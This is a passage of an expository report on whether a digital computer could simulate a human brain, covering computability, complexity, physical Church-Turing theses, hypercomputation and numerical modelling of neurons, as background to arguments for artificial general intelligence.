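# Can a Brain Be Simulated on a Digital Computer? Computability, Tractability and What They Imply for Artificial General Intelligence

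## What would it mean for a brain to be simulable?

Brain simulation is the use of computer programs to reproduce what a nervous system does. Neuroscientists use it to study how nerve cells work together. It also interests philosophers and AI researchers, because the possibility of simulating a whole human brain supports a well-known argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general cognitive abilities of a person. The argument is that the brain is a physical system, computers can simulate physical systems, and so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

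Critics have attacked every step, though they often mean different things by the same words. Someone who claims that a brain "cannot be simulated" may mean that no possible program could do it, or only that present computers are too slow. Evidence for the second claim doesn't support the first. Most of the terms used to distinguish these claims come from mathematics and computer science between the 1930s and the 1960s.

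### Algorithms and the Church-Turing thesis

An algorithm is a set of instructions precise enough to follow without thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives four conditions for what logicians call an effective method in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The method has a finite number of exact instructions. Following them without error produces the result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry them out with only pencil and paper, and would need no insight or ingenuity to do so. Long division, for example, meets all four conditions.

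The last condition is vague, since nobody has said exactly what counts as insight. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, replaced the informal idea with an exact one, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's internal state determine which rule applies. The rule specifies which symbol to write, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. A function (an assignment of one output to each input) is computable if some Turing machine, started on any input, eventually stops with the right output on its tape. Turing also showed that there is a universal Turing machine, which accepts a coded description of any other Turing machine and reproduces its behaviour. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory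 is limited.

Most functions are uncomputable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be put in a numbered list. The functions on whole numbers are too numerous to list this way, so most of them have no program that computes them. The best-known example comes from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would not. When given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

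The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It is about what a person can calculate by rote, which in 1936 was the job of a "computer". The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result that year, independently of Turing. Almost all logicians accept the thesis. One reason is that many different attempts to define "effective method" exactly have all picked out the same class of functions. Another is Turing's analysis of a person calculating by rote, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can take in only a few squares of paper at a time, and needs only finitely many "states of mind" to keep track of the work.

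The Church–Turing thesis is not directly about brains, though a surprising number of writers have missed this. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), the text of a 1990 lecture, argues that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, so it follows trivially that the brain can be simulated. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote, also in 1990, that a computer with enough memory and time can compute any rule-governed function. Taken at face value, that is false, because the halting function follows a definite rule and no computer can compute it. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) adopts Copeland's name for the mistake, the "Church–Turing fallacy". The thesis applies only to things already shown to be computable in the informal sense, so it cannot show that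 the brain is one of them.

If computable functions completely describe the brain's internal processes, and the brain's inputs are also computable, then a Turing machine can simulate the brain exactly. Copeland's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions of any other kind. Concluding that the brain can be simulated requires a further premise, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is the claim that a universal computer can compute, to any chosen accuracy, whatever a physical system does. This is a claim about physics, and neither Turing nor Church made it, but it still shares a name with the thesis they did propose. *Computational Complexity* (Mole 2025), an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, states the physical version and calls it simply the Church–Turing thesis.

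### Tractable and intractable problems

A function can be computable in principle but take too long to compute in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with two algorithms that always give the right answer. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers using at most five times as many divisions as the base-ten logarithm of the larger number. For numbers 60 binary digits long, that is at most about 90 divisions. Trial division finds a number's factors by testing every smaller number in turn. For a number of the same length, it can take more divisions than there have been seconds since the universe began.

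Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies such differences by analyzing how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. The times below are for a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

| Input size *n* | Linear growth (*n* steps) | Cubic growth (*n*³ steps) | Exponential growth (2ⁿ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
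| 50 | 50 nanoseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 100 nanoseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1 second | more than 10²⁸⁴ years |

Faster hardware barely helps in the last column. A machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times larger in the same time if running time grows cubically, but if it grows exponentially, the speedup adds only about ten to the largest manageable input size.

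The Cobham-Edmonds thesis identifies the tractable problems with those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) traces the thesis to two 1965 papers, one by Alan Cobham and one by Jack Edmonds. Edmonds's paper, *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, deals with forming as many pairs as possible from a group when only some pairings are allowed and nobody may be in two pairs. Trying every combination takes on the order of 2 to the power of the number of allowed pairings. With 50 people and 200 allowed pairings, that is about 10⁶⁰ steps, while the formula for Edmonds's algorithm gives about 500,000.

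Some polynomial algorithms, such as one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, are far too slow to use. Ladha and colleagues defend treating polynomial time as practical by appealing to experience. Once someone finds a polynomial algorithm for a problem of real interest, others usually lower the exponent. One method of factoring algebraic expressions, for example, started at around *n*⁸ steps, and its descendants now take about *n*³. They also point out that combining polynomial algorithms produces another polynomial algorithm, as one would want of any notion of practical computation. Cobham and Edmonds put the idea forward only as a suggestion, and it is probably best regarded as a useful convention. A polynomial algorithm for simulating a brain might still be too slow to be practical. With a billion interacting parts, a cubic algorithm needs 10²⁷ steps, or about 32 years on a machine that performs a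 billion billion steps a second.

A task is not intractable just because one method of doing it is slow. Factoring a number by trial division takes exponential time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* describes a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential (though faster than any polynomial), and no one has proved that a polynomial method is impossible. Likewise, an inefficient program for simulating brains would not show that the best possible program is slow. Claims of intractability also depend on the type of machine. Results about Turing machines carry over to real computers only if one kind of machine can imitate another without an exponential slowdown. Ladha and colleagues call this assumption the extended Church-Turing thesis and distinguish it from the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, whereas Mole uses the name Cobham-Edmonds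 for a version of it and adds that quantum mechanics is the only likely source of exceptions.

### Four senses of "cannot be simulated"

A person who denies that a computer can simulate some system may have any of these in mind:

- *Uncomputable*: no algorithm gives the answer, however long it runs. Software companies would pay well for a tool that could tell, for any program whatever, whether it will one day freeze in an endless loop. The halting problem rules that tool out.
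- *Intractable*: algorithms exist, but the work grows too fast with the size of the problem. Perfect play at chess on larger and larger boards is an example, since every known method searches a number of cases that grows exponentially.
- *Infeasible*: a tractable algorithm exists, but the machines or money available at a given date are insufficient. Nobody could have rendered a modern animated film on a home computer from 1985.
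- *Unavailable model*: a computer could run the simulation if someone supplied the equations, the parameters and the starting state, but nobody can obtain them. No one can reconstruct the exact weather over London on a June morning in 1300, because nobody measured it.

This report uses these four terms in these senses from here on. They differ in what could change the verdict. Better hardware can make an infeasible simulation feasible, but it can't make an uncomputable one computable. Obtaining an unavailable model requires better instruments, and the model may stay unavailable even if the arithmetic could run on a phone. Piccinini describes the ordinary scientific simulation as a program that combines known equations with data about initial conditions, so a missing measurement can prevent a simulation just as a missing algorithm can.

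Whether a brain can be simulated also depends on how accurate the simulation must be. Piccinini notes that a computer can trivially approximate every physical system if the approximation may be as poor as one likes, and that the claim becomes interesting, and hard to assess, only when somebody sets a standard. A brain simulation might have to reproduce the exact firing time of every neuron for a year, or only behave in ways that friends would recognise as typical of the person, and it could fail the first standard badly but still meet the second.

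### Being a computer, following an algorithm, being simulable

People often conflate three claims about the brain: that it is a computer, that it follows an algorithm, and that an algorithm can simulate it.

Searle gives an example of the second. A person doing long division consciously follows the steps of an algorithm, and a digital computer can follow the same steps. But long division is only one learned skill, and the example leaves open whether the person also follows a procedure when recognising a face, or whether the neurons at work during the division follow one of their own.

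To call the brain a computer is to claim that its own processes are computations and that those computations explain thinking. Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, defend this view largely by its success in explaining mental phenomena and by the success of computational models and AI. It is an empirical theory and could turn out to be false. Piccinini distinguishes mechanisms that perform computations, such as digital computers, from those that do not, such as stomachs. A system can compute without following written-out steps, at least if one counts analog computers, which handle continuously varying quantities instead of discrete symbols.

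Only the third claim is true of a storm. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into cells, starts from measurements of wind, temperature and pressure, and calculates how each cell will change over the next few minutes. Only the program, not the air, follows an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) likewise says that scientists can model rocks, rivers and planetary systems computationally, but that this does not mean any of them computes.

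Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a physical object a computer. On the most permissive account, an object performs a computation if its physical states can be matched to the computation's states so that the two change in step. This account counts far too many things as computers. A rock warming in the morning sun passes through a series of temperatures, and if we label them alternately 0 and 1, the rock has "computed" the sequence 0101. Stricter accounts require that each state cause the next, or that the pattern would still have held from a different starting state. They exclude the rock because the sun causes its temperature changes. Searle accepts that a stricter definition might exclude such cases, but he sees a deeper problem. He thinks physics alone cannot make a voltage or a temperature a symbol, because someone has to treat it as one.

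Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, formalize this worry mathematically. They call the rule that translates physical states into the variables of a computation a decoding map. An engineer who builds a laptop chooses its decoding map in advance, but a scientist who studies the brain has to infer or impose one, because the brain, like an insect colony or a single cell, is what the paper calls a "non-constructed" computer. In any natural system that can act as a universal Turing machine, each starting state encodes a program and some data. If one considers only the starting states that encode a particular program, the system computes what that program computes, and one can do this for every program. The same physical system therefore performs infinitely many computations, depending on the decoding.

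The question "which computation is the brain performing?" may have no single answer, but the question of whether a program can reproduce the brain's activity can still have one, provided we specify the activity and the accuracy wanted. People who argue over brain simulation often overlook this distinction. A post in The New Atlantis about a "cat-scale" brain simulation by IBM researchers said that all work on whole-brain emulation starts from the premise that the mind is a computer. A commenter replied by asking whether a jet engine is a Turing machine, and whether a computer can simulate one. The commenter has the stronger argument, because even if the brain is no more a computer than a jet engine is, that alone would not show that a computer cannot simulate it.

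### Emulation and the argument under test

A simulation, as the term is used here, is a program whose output matches some behaviour of a system. An emulation also matches the system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Suppose a pupil divides 851 by 23 on paper. A pocket calculator gives the same answer, 37, by a different method, so it simulates the pupil's result. A program that follows the pupil's working (23 into 85 goes three times, remainder 16, bring down the 1, 23 into 161 goes seven times) emulates the pupil at the level of written steps, though not at the level of neurons. Whole brain emulation would emulate one entire brain, using measurements of that brain or its species.

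Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, builds an argument on this idea. By "AI" Chalmers means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, which for present purposes comes to the same thing as AGI. In slightly simplified wording:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something intervenes, there will be AI before long.

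Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and the things that might intervene are disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. He defines a "machine" as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, and every organ other than the brain seems to fit that definition. He supports the second premise by pointing to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems. He also claims that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so one could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. The third premise rests on defining emulation as simulation close enough to reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour.

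Different critics reject different premises. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more than machines, which contradicts premise 1. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose rejected premise 2 by denying that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Searle and Ned Block accept that emulation is possible but deny that it would be enough to give a machine a mind. Chalmers avoids this last objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since, he argues, machines that behaved with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

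Chalmers replies to Penrose and Dreyfus that nothing in the argument requires the AI to be a computational system. If the brain uses some non-algorithmic quantum process, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. This may be enough to defend the conclusion that artificial intelligence is possible, but not the claim that a digital computer can simulate a brain. That claim requires a stronger version of premise 2, that people will be able to emulate the brain *on a digital computer*, and that version needs more evidence.

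In this stronger form, premise 2 is true only if four conditions hold, one for each sense of "cannot": an algorithm for the emulation must exist, the computation it needs must not grow intractably large, somebody must at some point have a large enough machine, and somebody must obtain the model and data to run on it.

| Step | Objection that would defeat it | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
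| Premise 1: the brain is a machine | Some part of human thought is not mechanical | Do Gödel's theorem or quantum physics put the mind beyond algorithms? |
| Premise 2: emulation is computable | Some brain process that matters has no algorithm | Do the laws of physics guarantee that a brain can be simulated? Can a digital machine reproduce continuous, noisy and chaotic activity? Do Gödel's theorem or quantum physics put the mind beyond algorithms? |
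| Premise 2: emulation is tractable | The work of finding or running the program grows too fast | Is building a human-like mind an intractable problem? |
| Premise 2: emulation is feasible | The machine would have to be impossibly large | Which level of detail would a simulation need? How much computing power would a human brain take? |
| Premise 2: the model is available | Nobody can measure what the program needs | What have brain simulations achieved so far? Can a living brain be captured in a mathematical model? |
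| Premise 3: an emulation would be AI | Matching the brain's workings does not produce a mind | Would a simulated brain have a mind? |
| Conclusion: there will be AI | The premises hold, but they say little about what engineers will build or when | What does simulability imply for expectations of AGI? |

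## Do the laws of physics guarantee that a brain can be simulated?

No known theorem guarantees that a computer can simulate a brain. The physical Church-Turing thesis implies that a computer can, but the thesis is a conjecture about nature. It has good support, and its critics have not yet found a real process that violates it.

### From clerks to machines

Turing's 1936 argument relied on the limits of a person with pencil and paper, who writes one symbol at a time, but machines need not share those limits. John Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. All the cells change at once, however many there are. A person with pencil and paper can't do that, so Turing's argument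 does not cover the Game of Life.

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, who had worked with Turing, extended the argument to machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gandy considered machines that move in separate steps without randomness, and laid down four principles that they should satisfy. The assumptions behind these principles include a minimum size for the machine's parts, a limited number of types of part, and a maximum speed at which one part can affect another. As a result, only a limited number of nearby parts can influence any given part in a single step. A Turing machine can work out the machine's next state by looking up what happens in each of these neighbourhoods in turn. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a machine satisfying the four principles can.

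Gandy excluded machines whose quantities vary continuously, and pointed out that Newtonian physics, which puts no limit on the speed of a signal, allows machines that a Turing machine cannot match. In the usual models of neurons, voltages vary continuously, so Gandy's theorem doesn't settle whether a brain can be simulated.

Many definitions of an effective method pick out the same class of functions. The definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can calculate by rote, so their agreement is evidence only about that. Some writers have argued from this agreement that the same class must also be the limit of what machines can do, an inference the encyclopedia entry calls the "equivalence fallacy".

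### Deutsch's principle and the quantum computer

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system, which includes anything on which someone could experiment. Physicists now call this proposal the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. A computer operates by finite means if its steps have some minimum duration, each step involves only a finite part of the machine, and a finite rule determines what happens.

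A simulation is perfect, in Deutsch's sense, if no one could distinguish it from the original by the results of any experiment. Each possible outcome of a measurement must have the same probability in both. A perfect simulation of a radioactive atom need not decay at the same moment as the real atom, but it must have the same chance of decaying in any given second.

Turing machines fail this test. In classical physics, a ball can rest at any point along a metre of track. There are more such points than possible finite inputs to a Turing machine, just as there are more functions than programs, so most positions cannot be represented exactly. A Turing machine also cannot produce true randomness.

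Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, whose memory consists of two-state elements now called qubits. For any angle θ, a qubit can be prepared that gives 0 with probability cos²θ and 1 with probability sin²θ when measured, so the computer's possible inputs form a continuum too. Deutsch argued that this machine can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, meaning one with a finite number of fully distinguishable states. By combining a few basic operations, it can approximate any change in such a system as closely as desired. The simulation can be perfect because the third law of thermodynamics prevents anyone from completely isolating a real system, so the system's behaviour is always slightly random. The computer can reproduce that behaviour exactly by choosing at random among finitely many operations that it performs exactly.

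Deutsch cited a result from black hole physics that limits how many distinguishable states a real object can have. Anything inside a surface of area *A* has at most e to the power *Ac*³/4ħ*G* states, where *c* is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, roughly the size of a head, the limit is a little over 10⁶⁸ bits of information, which is finite but more than any computer could ever hold. Deutsch thought the evidence favoured the principle but left open whether nature obeys it.

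A quantum computer cannot compute any function that a Turing machine can't, because its qubits follow equations that a Turing machine can solve to any number of digits, given enough time. The physical Church-Turing thesis requires only simulation to any chosen accuracy, so the ball on the track is not a counterexample, and Chalmers's argument needs nothing stronger at this step. Stephen Wolfram proposed a thesis of this kind in 1985, independently of Deutsch.

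### Is the simulation also efficient?

The extended Church-Turing thesis adds a claim about speed. In one version, if a physical device computes a function in time *T*(*n*) on inputs of size *n*, then a Turing machine can compute it in time *T*(*n*)ᵏ for some fixed *k*. If this were true, no physical device could be exponentially faster than an ordinary computer.

Quantum mechanics seems to let a machine solve some problems much faster than any classical computer could. A general description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination of 0s and 1s. Fifty qubits need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and 300 need about 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This shows only that the obvious method of simulation is slow. Peter Shor's algorithm is better evidence, because it lets a quantum computer factor whole numbers in polynomial time, much faster than any known classical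 method. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, call it a potential counterexample to the extended thesis. They add that some computer scientists doubt whether the quantum computer it requires is a physically reasonable machine. Nor has anyone proved that factoring is hard for classical machines.

A brain would still be computable even if the extended Church-Turing thesis were false. Simulating it might be intractable for ordinary computers, but only if thinking depends on large numbers of particles in a shared quantum state. In that case, a quantum computer might still be able to simulate it efficiently.

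### Why it is a conjecture

Deutsch compares the principle to the conservation of energy, since no single experiment could directly refute either one. To show that some object cannot be simulated, a physicist would have to rule out infinitely many programs. But physicists can test particular theories, and if a theory that passes its tests contradicts the principle, they should give up the principle. Deutsch also points out that even ordinary arithmetic depends on physics. We can build adding machines because the laws of nature happen to permit them, and other laws might have allowed a machine that solves the halting problem.

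Some of the relevant physics is known to be computable. In 1983 the mathematician John Baez proved this for the behaviour over time of any number of quantum particles that attract and repel one another electrically. Pratt (2008) cites the result in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Electrical forces between electrons and atomic nuclei account for most of chemistry, so this is probably the mathematical result that comes closest to covering brains. However, it leaves out magnetism and relativity, and a proof about equations can't show that the equations describe the world completely. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and deny that modern physics supports Deutsch's principle, because they think the models used in physics fit only artificial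 or idealised settings.

### Could a brain do more than a Turing machine?

Jack Copeland has argued for decades that the brain might do something no Turing machine can simulate. His argument starts from the O-machine, which Turing described in his 1938 doctoral thesis. An O-machine is a Turing machine with an added "oracle", a component that solves a problem no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem. Turing did not explain how an oracle might work. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland observes that an O-machine still follows a program, handles symbols and obeys exact rules. Proving that the brain does all these things would therefore not prove that a Turing machine can simulate it. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland adds that nothing now known rules out building such machines, or the brain being one.

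Computer scientists call such computation hypercomputation, and have devised several imaginary machines that would achieve it. One takes a second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after that, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. In that time it could solve the halting problem for any program by writing "no" on its tape, running the program, and changing the answer to "yes" if the program stops.

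István Németi and colleagues worked out a version based on general relativity. An ordinary computer stays on Earth, runs the program, and sends a signal if the program stops. An observer travels into a large rotating black hole, whose gravity makes the computer's endless future pass within a finite time on the observer's clock. If no signal has arrived by the end of that time, the program never stops. Németi thinks the observer could survive the trip.

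These machines show that hypercomputation is logically possible, and the black-hole version may even be consistent with general relativity. But the accelerating machine must speed up without limit, and the black-hole version needs a computer on Earth that runs forever with unlimited memory. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2011), a review of accelerating machines, suggests toning down claims to have "broken the Turing barrier". Copeland and Shagrir, who take hypercomputation seriously, concede that there is no evidence of any physical process that a Turing machine cannot simulate, but they think it premature to rule one out. The best-known candidate in the brain is the uncomputable collapse of quantum states in neurons, proposed by Roger Penrose.

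Copeland is right that this is an empirical question, but that doesn't make the two answers equally likely. An oracle in the brain would be an extraordinary discovery, and neuroscientists have found nothing that only an oracle could explain.

Even an oracle would not make a particular person's behaviour strictly uncomputable. The halting problem has no algorithm because it covers infinitely many programs. For any finite set of programs, a table of correct answers exists, and a computer could look them up. A person has a limited lifespan and can distinguish only a finite number of situations, so some enormous table would match that person's responses (or their probabilities, to any chosen accuracy). Nobody could fill in the table without access to the oracle, so in practice the model needed for the simulation would be unavailable.

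### A wave with an uncomputable height

The best-known candidate for uncomputable physics involves nothing as exotic as a black hole. Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, studied the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, such as sound:

∂²*u*/∂*t*² = ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*² + ∂²*u*/∂*z*²

Here *u* is the height of the wave at a given place and time, or the pressure if the wave is sound. A wave is computable if a program can take any position, to as many digits as it needs, and return the height there to any requested accuracy. Pour-El and Richards found a computable starting wave that evolves into an uncomputable one by time 1.

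A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting wave is at rest and has the same height *f*(*r*) everywhere at distance *r* from a central point. If the wave travels inwards at speed 1, its height at the centre at time 1 will be *f*(1) + *f*′(1), where *f*′ is the slope. The later height therefore depends on the starting wave's slope, which may not be computable even if the wave itself is.

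Such a wave can be built by running all possible programs side by side and listing those that stop, in the order they stop. Each program on the list adds a ripple at distance 1 from the centre. If the program is number *n* in the numbering of all programs and the *s*-th to stop, its ripple has a slope of 2⁻ⁿ at that distance, but a height of no more than 2⁻ˢ anywhere. To find the height of the starting wave to within 2⁻ᵏ, a computer only has to wait for the first *k* programs to stop, because all the later ripples together are too small to matter. This doesn't work for the total slope, because a program that stops very late may have a low number and so add a steep ripple. Anyone who could compute the total slope to any desired accuracy could work out which programs ever stop, which would solve the halting problem. The slope is therefore uncomputable, and so is the height at the centre at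 time 1.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong traced the problem to how one measures whether two waves are close. Two starting waves can have nearly identical heights everywhere and still produce very different waves later, because one has tiny, steep ripples and the other does not. In *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999), they proved that the problem disappears if the computer receives both the heights and the slopes of the starting wave to any accuracy it needs. It also disappears if closeness is measured by Sobolev norms, which take slopes into account in an averaged way. Including slopes makes physical sense because a wave's energy depends on its slope. By these standards, the starting wave of Pour-El and Richards was not computable.

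Could an engineer still use their wave to build a computer that outdoes Turing machines? Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, a post to the same mailing list, considers three ways to try:

- Prepare the starting wave exactly. This would take infinitely many measurements.
- Prepare a series of waves whose heights come closer and closer to the right ones. The later waves need not settle down to any answer.
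- Match the slopes as well. The later waves then do approach the uncomputable one, but no algorithm can supply the slopes, so the engineer would need the answer in order to set up the experiment.

Real materials add a further obstacle because they consist of atoms. If the first ripple were half a metre wide and each later one half as wide as the last, the thirty-fourth would be narrower than an atom, and the wave equation would no longer describe what happens. Pratt argues that the uncomputable wave depends on treating physics as classical, since Baez's proof gives the opposite result for quantum particles. The example is still mathematically valuable because it shows that computable starting data do not guarantee computable solutions, even for an ordinary-looking equation.

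### Undecidability and the simulated universe

More recently, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that no computer could simulate the whole universe. If they were right, the laws of physics would no longer guarantee that a computer can simulate any given part of it, such as a brain.

The paper assumes that a final theory of physics would be a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. It would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem then implies that some true statements in the theory's language cannot be proved from its axioms. The paper identifies these statements with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. A complete theory would therefore need a non-algorithmic ingredient, which the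 paper calls a truth predicate, to determine whether the unprovable statements are true. The paper concludes that the universe cannot be a simulation, because any simulation runs on an algorithm and would lack this ingredient.

Redden replies in *Provability vs. Execution* (December 2025) that proving facts about a system is different from running it. The Game of Life can imitate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. A laptop can still calculate each successive generation of any finite pattern without answering this question. Undecidability would stop a simulation only if the system had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. That would be hypercomputation, and Redden notes that there is no evidence for it.

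The objection succeeds, although Redden weakens it by using the Church-Turing thesis to explain why nobody has built a hypercomputer. Only the physical version of the thesis could explain that, and that version is the claim in dispute.

Copeland and Shagrir had already drawn much the same distinction when discussing a result that Faizal and colleagues use as evidence. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every material in a certain family of idealised models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. The proof encodes the halting problem in an infinite lattice of atoms. Copeland and Shagrir point out that a Turing machine may still be able to simulate each of the physical processes involved, to any accuracy, even though no algorithm can answer some general questions about them. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* describes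 this kind of uncomputability as routine, since it arises for any system that could be used to build a Turing machine, including colliding billiard balls, and notes that the state of the system at any given time remains computable.

The argument by Faizal and colleagues has other gaps. They define the "true" statements of their theory as those that hold for the whole numbers, but give no derivation connecting the unprovable ones to black holes. They also overstate a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove that the complexity of any particular string of symbols exceeds a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues claim that every statement above a certain level of complexity is undecidable. A counterexample is the statement that a random million-digit number equals itself. It is extremely complex, in the sense that no short program could print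 it, but its proof takes one line.

Faizal and colleagues also suggest that their truth predicate acts in nature, for instance by triggering the collapse of quantum states. If it did, the universe might be impossible to simulate. But Gödel's theorem gives no reason to believe that it does, and the paper reports no observation that supports the idea. Without such a process, undecidability does not prevent a computer from simulating a brain. There may be no general method for deciding whether an idealised brain with unlimited time and memory would ever think of a particular sentence, but a computer could still work out what that brain would do in the next second.

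## Can a digital machine reproduce continuous, noisy and chaotic brain activity?

The voltage across a neuron's membrane and the concentrations of the chemicals around it can take any value within their ranges. A digital machine stores each number with a limited number of digits and moves time forward in steps. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to digital minds, describes two arguments that start from this difference. The first is that the brain's processing is essentially analog. The exact timing of a spike (the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals) may carry information, for instance in the sense of smell, and Milinkovic and Aru's "biological computationalism" treats the brain's mixture of spikes and continuous change as part of how it computes. The second, from Landgrebe and Smith, is that consciousness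 depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment, which a digital machine can only approximate.

The physical Church-Turing thesis requires only approximation, so these objections succeed only if errors don't shrink with more computation, if the brain relies on digits that every digital machine leaves out, or if the computation needed grows intractably.

### Cutting time into steps

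The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that neuroscientists use. Its membrane stores electric charge and slowly leaks it. Input current raises the voltage *V*, and when *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and *V* drops back to a reset value. Between spikes the voltage obeys

τ d*V*/d*t* = *E* − *V* + *RI*

where *E* is the resting voltage, *R* the membrane's resistance, *I* the input current, and τ a time constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. Reasonable values for a neuron in the cortex are a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Suppose the current is strong enough that *RI* is 30 millivolts, and the neuron starts at rest.

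Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation numerically, treats the rate of change as constant during each step. At the start the right-hand side is −70 + 70 + 30 = 30, so the voltage rises at 30/20 = 1.5 millivolts per millisecond, and a step of one millisecond takes it to −68.5. The exact value is −68.537, because the rise slows slightly during that millisecond. The program then works out a new rate from the new voltage and takes the next step. After 10 milliseconds the exact voltage is −58.196 millivolts, and Euler's method gives:

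| Time step | Number of steps | Computed voltage (mV) | Error (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1 | −55.000 | 3.196 |
| 5 ms | 2 | −56.875 | 1.321 |
| 1 ms | 10 | −57.962 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 ms | 100 | −58.173 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 ms | 1,000 | −58.194 | 0.002 |

Once the steps are short, shortening them tenfold cuts the error about tenfold. Better methods need far fewer steps. The standard Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the rate of change four times per step, gets within a millionth of a millivolt of the exact voltage in ten steps.

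Steps that are too long can produce behaviour that the original equation doesn't have. *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, 2026) gives the example d*z*/d*t* = 1 − 2*z*. Its continuous solution settles at ½, but with steps of length 1 and a start at 0, the computed value alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With steps of 40 milliseconds and no threshold, the neuron above would likewise swing between −70 and −10 millivolts. Bournez also proved that for every Turing machine that always halts, there is a polynomial differential equation that carries out the machine's computation whether it runs continuously or in steps of any size up to 1. These equations are engineered, with a built-in clock, and nobody has shown that brains resemble them.

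If *RI* is exactly 20 millivolts, the voltage approaches the threshold of −50 millivolts without ever reaching it, while any stronger current eventually makes the neuron fire. A program that knows the current to finitely many digits can't always tell which case it has. Kawamura (2010) notes in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* that every computable function of real numbers is continuous, whereas whether this neuron fires changes abruptly at the threshold. But a real neuron held at its threshold fires at random moments, because its voltage fluctuates. Its probability of firing within the next second changes smoothly with the current, and a program can compute that probability.

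### Connections with infinitely many digits

There is a serious mathematical case that the missing digits could matter. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied networks with a fixed number of simple model neurons. At each step, every neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1. If all the weights are rational (ratios of whole numbers), the networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If even one weight may be irrational, then for every yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s, including the halting problem, there is a network that can answer it, though the time it takes may grow exponentially with the length of the string.

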